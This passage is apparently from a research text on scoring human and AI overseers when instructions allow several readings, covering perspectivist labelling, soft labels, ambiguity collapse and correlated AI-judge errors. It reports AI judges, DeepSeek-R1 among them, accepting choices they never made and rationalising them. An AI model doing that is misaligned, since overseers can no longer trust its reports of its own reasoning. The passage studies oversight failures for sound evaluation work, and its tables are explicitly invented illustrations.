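Researchers who can't remove the ambiguity have to decide how to score the items it affects. Suppose two readings of the instructions imply opposite verdicts on 10% of the supplier reports, 60% of experts follow one reading, and the experts make no mistakes. Three overseers are each right on 90% of the clear reports. On the ambiguous reports, two are also right 90% of the time under their own readings, and the third tosses a coin.

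| Scoring rule | Careful, majority reading | Careful, minority reading | Tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the experts' majority verdict | 90% | 82% | 86% |
| Drop the ambiguous reports | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Accept any defensible verdict | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| Match an expert chosen at random | 87% | 85% | 86% |
| Match the correct verdict under the overseer's stated reading | 90% | 90% | 86% |

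Matching the majority rewards sharing its reading, so the coin-tosser beats a careful overseer who follows the minority.

Dropping ambiguous reports removes that unfairness, but the score no longer measures how overseers handle them. In practice, dropping every report on which experts disagree also removes difficult ones. An overseer who is 95% accurate on the easier three-quarters of the reports and 75% accurate on the rest would score 95% instead of 90% if the rest were dropped. This rewards accuracy on easy reports and hides the benefit of any tool that helps mainly with hard ones.

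If researchers accept any defensible verdict, they will count a pass-or-fail judge as correct on any ambiguous report, even if it hasn't read the report. They will also count an overseer as correct when it believes a recommendation is compulsory but passes a report without noticing that one is missing.

Scoring an overseer against the spread of expert opinion rewards it for predicting what experts will say. If the overseer gives a probability instead of a verdict, a forecast that 60% of experts will pass a report earns a perfect score when 60% do. The measure that Guerdan and colleagues prefer for choosing AI judges similarly uses the share of people who would accept each answer. But if 40% of experts wrongly believe that leases aren't debts, an overseer scores best by predicting that mistake too. Scoring this way also requires many experts, because with ten, the observed share typically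 differs from the true share by about 15 points.

Only the last rule in the table treats the two careful overseers equally and still penalises guessing. It requires reference answers for every reading and requires overseers to state their reading before they judge.

Researchers can also report a range. With *r* at 5% and *m* at 10%, the reference answer differs from the correct verdict under the overseer's reading on 14% of items. The accuracy of an overseer who scores 78.8% is then between 64.8%, if all of those items are among the matches, and 92.8%, if they are all among the mismatches. This range doesn't depend on assuming that mistakes are independent. It also gives researchers a reason to improve their reference answers, because halving the 14% would halve the range's width.

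## Keeping several labels or settling on one

When a brief allows two readings, researchers can choose one and correct the verdicts that follow the other, or they can keep both sets of verdicts. *Perspectivism* is the view that researchers should keep differing labels as information instead of merging them into one.

### The case for each

A company that chooses suppliers from the 200 reports has to accept or reject each one, and will want similar reports to get the same verdict. Social media companies also need consistency. As Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues point out in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), these companies moderate posts under their own detailed policies, so their training data has to follow those policies. A single rule also makes a disagreement between judges easier to act on, because either a judge misapplied the rule or the rule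 has a gap. People can also challenge a rule they can read. For example, a supplier can object to a brief that makes recommendations compulsory, but not to a standard that exists only in the judges' habits.

Perspectivists reply that many tasks have no single right answer. In *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), Aroyo and Welty describe people labelling how two medical terms in a sentence are related. One sentence says that patients with kidney failure who received gadolinium agents show signs of a disease. Some people labelled the disease a side effect of the agents, and others labelled the agents its cause. Both labels are reasonable, and most experts couldn't tell from the sentence which one applied.

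Aroyo and Welty argue that more detailed guidelines remove disagreement without improving quality, because people end up choosing labels they may not believe. For example, one project's guidelines told annotators to assume that geographic relations never change, so a sentence about Monica Lewinsky coming "here" to escape the chaos in the capital counted as placing her in the capital.

Majority voting hides the minority view more completely as the panel grows. If 60% of judges would pass a report and 40% would fail it, a majority vote of nine judges passes it 73% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 passes it 98% of the time. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, worry that AI systems trained on majority labels present the majority's opinion as objective advice. They add that on hard cases the real experts may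 be the minority. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), who reviewed annotation research from 2020 to 2025, call it a "positivistic fallacy" to treat disagreement as technical noise.

The two sides are closer than these slogans suggest. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be right. But she accepts that some questions, such as whether a picture contains a bird, have a single right answer.

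### Enforcing a rule or recording beliefs

Röttger and colleagues argue that researchers should decide what the labels are for before labelling begins. In *prescriptive labelling*, judges apply the one belief set out in the guidelines, so a disagreement between them can be an error. In *descriptive labelling*, judges give their own beliefs, as they would in a survey, so the same disagreement can be data.

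| | Prescriptive, current brief | Prescriptive, with a rule that recommendations are optional | Descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging firm: Judge A fails the report for having no recommendation | A gap in the brief | Judge A's error | Two beliefs worth recording |
| Haulage firm: Judge B misses the wrong debt | Judge B's error | Judge B's error | Still an error, but harder to detect |

Verdicts can still be invalid under descriptive labelling. Judge B doesn't believe that a wrong debt figure is acceptable, so recording a pass misrepresents B's view. But without a correct label for comparison, researchers can't easily tell this verdict from a sincere minority opinion.

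To illustrate the contrast, Röttger and colleagues randomly split 60 people into three groups of 20 and had everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Group | Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
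| Control | Same as the prescriptive group | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two judges. The control group shows that asking people to apply a standard achieves little if the standard is only a short definition. Its members seem to have used their own views instead, since the posts they disagreed on didn't differ systematically from those the descriptive group disagreed on. The detailed guidelines clearly made people more consistent, though part of the gain may have come from preventing mistakes.

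Röttger and colleagues mainly criticize datasets whose labels neither follow one rule nor properly show what people think. The supplier brief has this problem because it asks judges to apply a standard but leaves part of that standard up to them.

### Training on differing labels

A *soft label* records the share of judges who chose each answer. Suppose ten judges assess three kinds of supplier report, and a developer trains a reward model to predict whether a report passes.

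| Report | Judges who pass it | Majority label | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, with a recommendation | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Sound, without a recommendation | 6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Wrong debt figure | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |

A common training penalty is

−*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)

where *q* is the label and *p* is the model's predicted probability of a pass. The penalty is lowest when *p* equals *q*, so a model that fits its training data well will score the second kind of report close to 1 with majority labels and close to 0.6 with soft labels.

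Suppose the developer uses these scores to train the agent that writes the reports, and deducts 0.1 for the extra length of a recommendation. With majority labels, a sound report earns 1 without a recommendation and 0.9 with one, so the agent learns to leave it out. With soft labels, the report earns 0.6 without a recommendation and 0.9 with one, so the agent learns to include it. If two more judges had insisted on recommendations, the majority label for a report without one would have flipped to 0, and the agent trained on majority labels would have learned to include a recommendation. The soft label would have fallen only to 0.4, and the agent trained on soft labels would still have learned to include one.

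Soft labels don't record who gave which verdict. A label of 0.5 could mean that half the judges fail every report without a recommendation, or that every judge fails half of them. An *annotator model* can separate these two cases because it predicts how a particular judge would label a new item.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that builds on such predictions. The user decides how many seats on a jury go to people with particular characteristics. The system repeatedly fills those seats with matching annotators from the dataset, predicts each one's verdict, and averages the verdicts for each jury. The final result is the median of those averages. Suppose the system predicts that 30% of procurement managers and 80% of accountants would pass the packaging firm's report. Juries of eight managers and four accountants would give the report an average of 5.6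 passes out of 12, so it would usually fail. With four managers and eight accountants, the average would be 7.6 and the report would usually pass.

### How well systems predict individual judges

Plank complained in 2022 that most papers proposing methods for learning from varied labels still scored those methods against a single correct label. The Learning With Disagreements competition scores systems on how well they predict the variation. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on its third edition, in which 15 teams predicted soft labels, individual annotators' labels or both. The next table gives the error in predicting individual annotators' labels. For irony and inference, this is an error rate. For the other two tasks, it is the average distance from the annotator's rating as a share of the scale.

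| Task | Annotators | Best system | Always giving the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony in online replies | 506 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Sarcasm | 872 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Whether two questions mean the same | 4 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 4 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

The gains were largest on the last two tasks, where the same four people labelled everything and explained their labels. The best systems on those tasks used the explanations, so these systems might do worse with judges who give only verdicts. On the irony task, only the winning team did significantly better than always giving the most common label.

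The overall winner, Opt-ICL, gave a language model as many of an annotator's past labels as possible. Those examples greatly improved its predictions, while age, gender and other demographic details made almost no difference. Another team, however, found nationality and ethnicity useful in a smaller model. The top three systems all predicted individual annotators' labels first and then combined the predictions into soft labels. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* that this worked well for their second-placed entry.

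Systems earn these scores by predicting what people wrote, whether or not they meant it. The inference task used the first-round labels from Weber-Genzel and colleagues' study, before the annotators reviewed them, so a system could gain credit for predicting a label that the annotator later withdrew. Soft labels from small groups are also imprecise. The irony items had about five labels each, and if 60% of all possible annotators would call a reply ironic, the share among five has a standard error of 22 percentage points. Aroyo and Welty found that the overall pattern of labels in their medical task stabilized at about 15 people per sentence. The competition also tested only annotators whose earlier labels the systems had seen, so it doesn't show how well the systems would predict a new judge's labels.

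Xu and Jurgens survey more than 110 works and describe a gradual shift from predicting a consensus to predicting individuals, then groups, and recently whole distributions of opinion. The most successful models learn about each annotator separately but also use other annotators' labels when an annotator has few. Few models include features of the task itself, such as the wording of the instructions. A model could therefore treat Judge A's tendency to fail reports that lack recommendations as a fixed trait, when adding one sentence to the brief would change A's verdicts.

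### Mistakes, decisions and whose views count

*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) argues that some assumptions about why annotators disagree still need attention, even though perspectivists have challenged others. One difficulty with keeping several labels is that some of them are mistakes. In the worked example, the report with the wrong debt figure earned 0.1 because one judge missed the error, whereas majority voting would have removed that judge's verdict.

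Aroyo and Welty reply that keeping disagreement doesn't mean keeping careless workers. They set aside the least clear sentences, then look for workers who consistently disagree with the crowd and don't generally agree with any other worker. They report that these measures are more than 90% effective. But the method is meant to identify bad workers, not a good worker's occasional mistakes, and it wouldn't flag a group that shared a false belief about leases. It could also exclude the only person with a valid but unusual reading. Basile and colleagues list separating subjectivity from error as an open problem, and ask when it is possible.

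A second objection to keeping several labels is that a deployed system must still act. Developers can keep the labels and merge them only when the system makes a decision. Röttger and colleagues cite work on detecting abuse in which models that learned from each annotator predicted the merged label better than models trained on that label alone. A company worried about bad suppliers could also require a predicted pass rate of 80% instead of a majority, though that threshold is also a rule that someone has to choose and defend.

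Choosing whose views count is harder. Röttger and colleagues note that capturing a representative spread of opinion on each item takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators, and cite a study that recruited 641 people but covered only 15 examples. Restricting the panel to experts doesn't avoid the choice. In Aroyo and Welty's study, medical experts often marked a relation they knew to be true even though the sentence didn't express it, while other people read more literally.

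Xu and Jurgens warn that grouping people by demographics can reproduce stereotypes. They also find that researchers usually measure gaps between groups without stating what would be fair. A single rule has the same problem, because whoever sets it decides whose view to enforce. Writing the rule down or publishing the jury's composition at least lets other people see that choice.

### AI judges and contested terms

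When an AI model settles on one meaning of a contested term, it bypasses the people who would normally argue about it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this *ambiguity collapse*. People do this too, but the paper gives three reasons to worry more about models: one model can apply its choice to a huge number of cases, users tend to treat its reply as the final answer, and there is usually no identifiable author and no way to appeal.

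One of their examples is an American insurance dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". A judge asked ChatGPT whether the word's ordinary meaning covered the installation and got a confident yes, but other prompts produced the opposite answer. A court would normally compare the possible meanings and publish reasons that lawyers could challenge.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore object to He and colleagues' attempts to make AI judges interpret constitutional rules more consistently. They see several defensible moral positions in what He and colleagues treat as inconsistency to reduce. They would be more worried if every model agreed, because nobody would notice that the models had made a choice. The Thai bar examination shows how this could happen, since the main AI judges agreed fairly well but none followed Examiner A's reading. Still, some disagreement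 between models may come from misapplying the rule.

Defining the terms in a rubric removes ambiguity but not vagueness, so an AI judge still has to decide borderline cases. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content moderation method that applies several paraphrases of the same policy to each post and sends the post to the people who wrote the policy if the verdicts differ. This could reveal unclear wording, but AI judges sometimes change their verdicts after a harmless rewording, so some posts will be flagged because the judge is unstable rather than because the policy is unclear.

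The paper makes a conceptual argument with examples but doesn't measure how often the harms occur. It also accepts that models often have to choose one interpretation to be useful.

### When one rule is necessary

If two suppliers compete for the same contract, their reports should meet the same standard, so the company has to decide whether recommendations are required. Exams and content moderation also need a common rule, because one person's result affects how fairly others are treated. Researchers can still start with descriptive labelling to find out which readings people hold, then choose one and label prescriptively.

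Several answers are more useful when readers can choose between them. An AI judge could tell a manager that the packaging firm's report passes if recommendations are optional and fails if they are compulsory. Developers can also report several scores for a system that must act in a single way. A mental health chatbot sends one reply to each message, but its developers could publish separate ratings under the three psychiatrists' incompatible frameworks instead of an average.

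Giving each user a verdict under their own reading also has a drawback. Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that people may talk past one another if an AI model interprets the same word differently for each of them. Two managers could both hear that a report had "passed" and not realise that only one of them had required a recommendation, so each verdict should come with the reading it was based on.

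## When mistakes are taken for legitimate differences of reading

If researchers accept more than one reading of the brief, an overseer can excuse a mistake by claiming to have followed a different reading. For example, Judge B, as the overseer, might learn that the expert failed the haulage firm's report and reply that one wrong figure doesn't matter. The researchers might then record the disagreement as a difference in interpretation.

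Such excuses can raise a score a lot. Suppose the expert makes no mistakes, and an overseer's verdicts differ from the expert's on 30 of the 200 reports.

| Treatment of the 30 mismatches | Verdicts counted as right | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count all 30 as mistakes | 170 | 85% |
| Excuse 20 as alternative readings | 190 | 95% |
| Excuse only the 8 that really were alternative readings | 178 | 89% |

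The overseer made 22 mistakes, but researchers who excuse 20 verdicts count only 10. If they ask for reasons only when the verdicts differ, excusing verdicts can only raise the overseer's score, because an overseer who failed a bad report for a bad reason still gets credit. Excuses can also distort comparisons between overseers with and without an AI assistant. If those with the assistant use it to write their explanations, researchers may excuse more of their mistakes, and the assistant will seem to improve accuracy.

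### Sincere reasons for choices nobody made

Judge B may believe the excuse. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose the better of two AI responses and explained each choice. Four times per person, the explanation page secretly showed the rejected response as the chosen one. People failed to report the swap in 91% of these 200 trials. One participant chose a sensible account of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the other response, which said that Lucifer was a planet. Explanations after unnoticed swaps were about as long as explanations of real choices and took about as long to write.

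The experiment shows that a person can sincerely defend a verdict with reasons that played no part in it, but the 91% doesn't measure how often judges invent readings. Many of the choices may have been close, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, so some may have noticed a swap and said nothing.

Some AI judges also accept a choice they did not make. Wu told 15 models that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine almost never accepted this claim, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of trials. When the model's first reply gave only its choice, without its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, though most models showed no significant increase. Researchers should therefore save an AI judge's original reasoning instead of asking for an explanation later.

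### Five tests of a claimed reading

A claimed reading should excuse a verdict only if the reading is reasonable and the judge actually followed it. The next table shows invented results for five tests applied to the two supplier reports.

| Test | Packaging firm: Judge A says a recommendation is required | Haulage firm: Judge B says one wrong figure doesn't matter | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
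| The judge stated the reading before seeing other verdicts | Pass: A wrote "no recommendation" beside the verdict | Fail: B's original explanation didn't mention the debt | A reading that the judge followed but didn't write down |
| The text of the brief supports it | Pass: the brief has no rule, and a recommendation would help the reader choose a supplier | Fail: a tenfold error in the debt affects whether the firm is sound | An invented reading that happens to fit the text |
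| It predicts verdicts on new reports | Pass: A fails other sound reports that lack a recommendation | Fail: B fails reports with similar errors when a researcher highlights them | A consistent false belief, which also predicts verdicts |
| It survives a retest | Pass: A fails the report again a month later | Fail: B withdraws the pass after rereading the report with the accounts | A genuine reading held by a judge who finds both readings reasonable and switches |
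| It rests on no checkable falsehood | Pass: A doesn't claim that the brief states the rule | Fail: B relied on a debt of £2 million, when the accounts show £20 million | A falsehood that the researchers also believe |

The people in Wu's experiment invented reasons right after choosing. This casts doubt on Chew and colleagues' claim that explanations written during labelling capture a person's reasoning at the time rather than a later rationalisation.

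To test B's claim, researchers need new reports where the claim would change the verdict, such as otherwise good reports with one serious wrong figure. They should highlight the wrong figure and show the correct one beside it. Otherwise B might miss the error again and pass the report, which would seem to confirm the claim.

Researchers should also check verdicts that B gave before anyone questioned the pass. Wu cites earlier research in which people chose between faces, and secretly swapping their choices influenced what they chose later. A judge who invents a reading might similarly start to follow it, and then pass both the retest and the test on new reports.

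A changed verdict doesn't always mean the original was a mistake. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026) describes one expert who labelled the same texts more than once. The expert divided them into segments consistently but labelled the segments less consistently, including where more than one reading was legitimate.

Consistency also doesn't make a verdict right. If Judge B had written early on that leases aren't debts, which is false, it could pass three of the tests and fail only when researchers checked the brief and the accounting rules. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) looks for stable habits in how the four annotators from Weber-Genzel and colleagues' study chose and explained labels. Such habits could help a model imitate an annotator, but they don't show that the labels are justified.

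B's verdict on the packaging firm needs testing too. B may have passed the report because B considered recommendations optional, or may not have noticed that one was missing. If someone points out the omission and B then says the report should have had a recommendation, the pass was a mistake, even though another judge could reasonably defend it. If the report also stated the firm's debt incorrectly, treating recommendations as optional wouldn't excuse the pass.

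### Fixing the rules in advance

Researchers who want their overseer to do well may accept weak excuses. Blind coding reduces this risk, especially if the coders also test the expert's explanations and don't know how their decisions affect the score.

Before seeing any verdicts, the researchers can also write down which readings they will accept, which tests a claim must pass and how they will score unclear claims. *Constructed Criteria* reports three studies in which people redefined a job's requirements to suit applicants of the gender they favoured. When people committed to the criteria before learning the applicant's gender, the discrimination disappeared. These studies were about hiring, so the effect might be weaker when researchers code explanations.

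A fixed list of readings will leave out any that nobody expected. Researchers can add a reading later if they apply it to every overseer and to all of each overseer's verdicts. For example, if B defends a verdict by saying that recommendations are optional, then any verdict in which B failed a sound report only for lacking a recommendation counts as a mistake.

Researchers who use control items to check how lenient the coders are can also correct the score. Suppose the overseer makes 11 mistakes on control items and the coders excuse 6 of them. If they are equally lenient on the real reports and accept every genuine reading, the number of genuine readings, *g*, satisfies

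20 = *g* + (6/11)(30 − *g*)

This gives *g* = 8 and a corrected score of 89%. But 11 mistakes are too few for a precise correction. The 95% interval for the share of mistakes that the coders excuse is about 28% to 79%, so *g* could be anywhere from zero to 16.

### Slips of attention and differences of opinion

In *Analyzing Disagreements*, Beigman Klebanov, Beigman and Diermeier (2008) tried to separate overlooked items from real disagreements. Nine people read 151 British newspaper articles and marked paragraphs that contained metaphors of love, vehicles, authority or building. An unmarked paragraph counted as having no metaphor, so a missing mark could mean either that the reader disagreed or that they weren't paying attention.

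The researchers treated a metaphor as deliberately marked if at least four people marked it. If everyone had marked paragraphs at random at their usual rates, that much agreement would have occurred less than 0.03% of the time. Four to eight weeks after reading each article, seven of the nine people reviewed every mark anyone had made, mixed with some random ones.

| | Marked by at least four people | Marked by fewer | Random marks |
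|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by all reviewers | 95% | 46% | 6% |
| Accepted by reviewers who hadn't made the mark | 91% | 41% | – |
| Rejected by reviewers who had made the mark | 4% | 23% | – |

Beigman Klebanov and colleagues conclude that most of the missing marks in the left-hand column were slips and that about 9% probably reflected real differences of opinion. The random marks show that reviewers didn't accept everything, but most random paragraphs probably contained nothing like a metaphor, so those marks were easy to reject. Some reviewers may have accepted a plausible mark because someone suggested it, and the study didn't test for this with marks that were plausible but wrong. The 9% could also include people who made the same mistake twice, and the figure covers only the 238 of 715 marked items that at least four people had marked.

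Passing is a similar default for supplier reports, because a judge who notices no fault will usually pass the report. When B passes a report that the expert failed, researchers can show B the line the expert objected to, along with unusual but correct lines from other reports, and ask which contain serious faults. If B compares each line with the accounts and then identifies the error in the debt, B probably missed it the first time.

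### Errors hidden by good writing

AI systems can write fluent, confident text whether or not it is correct. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to answer either assertively or cautiously. The researchers annotated 300 examples for each type of error themselves and compared their annotations with the errors that online workers reported. The workers reported too few factual errors, especially in assertive answers. The researchers acknowledge that their annotations weren't strictly unbiased, and the models are now old.

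In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people an AI model's explanation of a moral verdict. Most explanations contained a planted error. People reported an error in 47.0% of explanations with neutral wording and 40.5% of those with confident wording, but their agreement with the verdict and trust in the system barely changed. These averages appear to include explanations with no planted error, so part of the drop may come from fewer false alarms.

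People noticed 39% of omissions, compared with 69% of contradictions and 66% of invented details. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the explanations that had none. An omission, such as leases left out of a supplier report, is hard to notice because there is no incorrect text to see. Six AI models also found omissions harder to detect than the other errors. A prompt aimed at omissions caught 90% of them but also flagged half of the sound explanations.

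A judge misled by the writing may think the disagreement is about style. If the haulage report is clear and confident, B may find it convincing and assume the expert failed it because they wanted a more cautious tone. To test for this, researchers could give one group of judges the original report and another group a plainly written version with the same figures. If more judges catch the debt error in the plain version, the original's style was probably hiding it.

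A judge's confidence is a poor guide to whether the verdict is right. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), programmers judged AI-written statements about what a piece of code should do. They recognised 73.9% of the correct statements as correct, but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones as incorrect, and were about equally confident either way.

Persuasive styles don't always reduce accuracy. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) compared eight ways for an AI to present advice during fact-checking and found that even adversarial ones improved accuracy, apparently by making people more careful. However, the styles people preferred weren't the ones that helped them most.

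### Mistakes that cause no disagreement

Researchers can code the reasons for disagreements, ask judges to reconsider them, or adjudicate them, but each method covers only disputed items. None of them can find a mistake that both judges make, because the judges agree on that item.

Suppose Judges A and B each make mistakes on 5% of the supplier reports. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on an average of about 0.5 reports in 200. If they were wrong together 7.7 times as often, as the three leading AI judges were in Hossain and colleagues' study, the average would be about four. Those four would normally be among the 140 reports on which A and B agree. A random check of 30 of the 140 would miss all four about 38% of the time.

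AI judges may share more than occasional mistakes. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) compared five AI judges with three human raters on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. The table gives the average correlation between two judges' scores.

| Criterion | Two AI judges | AI judge and human | Two humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
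| Invented content | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Task requirements met | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

The AI judges agreed with one another more than with people on all three criteria. The correlation between AI judges and humans was 58% of the human level for language, 66% for invented content and 88% for task requirements. Mukherjee and colleagues call language and invented content subjective, and task requirements verifiable. Calling invented content subjective is debatable, since researchers can often check whether an answer invents something.

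Averaging more AI judges reduced their individual quirks but not what they had in common. For language, the average of all five AI judges had a correlation of about 0.38 with the average of two human raters, compared with 0.43 for the remaining human. Mukherjee and colleagues' projection for an unlimited number of similar AI judges comes to only about 0.40. The researchers can't tell whether the AI judges overlook something that people notice, which could be a judging error, or notice it and give it less weight, which could be a reasonable reading.

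Even a unanimous verdict can be wrong. When all nine of Kohli's AI judges chose the same label for a sentence pair, that label differed from the human majority's 9% of the time, though some of those labels may have been reasonable minority readings. Choosing judges from different companies may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found that errors by leading models from different companies were about as strongly correlated as errors by models from the same company. Adding weaker open models to the panel provided more independent evidence, but the larger panel's majority verdict was slightly less accurate than that of the best three models. The researchers recommend using a small set of trusted examples, similar to control items, to find shared mistakes.

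Judges can also agree despite reading a text differently. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) found that annotators who chose the same label had understood the text differently in about 13% of cases.

### Treating a valid reading as a mistake

Researchers can also be too strict. If they reject all eight genuine readings in the example, the overseer scores 85% instead of 89%. They may then train the overseer to abandon a defensible reading without fixing the gap in the brief. They also lose information that Plank argues is worth keeping.

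Relying on colleagues' approval can mean treating legitimate differences as mistakes. In a study by Weber-Genzel et al., where errors were mixed in with legitimate differences, reviewers rejected 118 explanations for the label "neutral", but the people who wrote them still endorsed 92 of them. Some of the 92 may have been wrong, but a rule based on approval would count them all as mistakes.

Requiring a claim to pass all five tests can also be too strict. If each test wrongly rejected 10% of genuine readings, independently of the others, the five together would reject 41%. Researchers could instead require every claim to fit the brief and the facts, then weigh the other three tests together as evidence of whether the judge really followed the reading.

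If researchers are too strict on some claims and too lenient on others, they can produce a score that looks right. Suppose they accept five of the eight genuine readings and also excuse three of the 22 mistakes. The score is still the correct 89%, but they have misclassified six verdicts, and any feedback they give the overseer on those six will be wrong.
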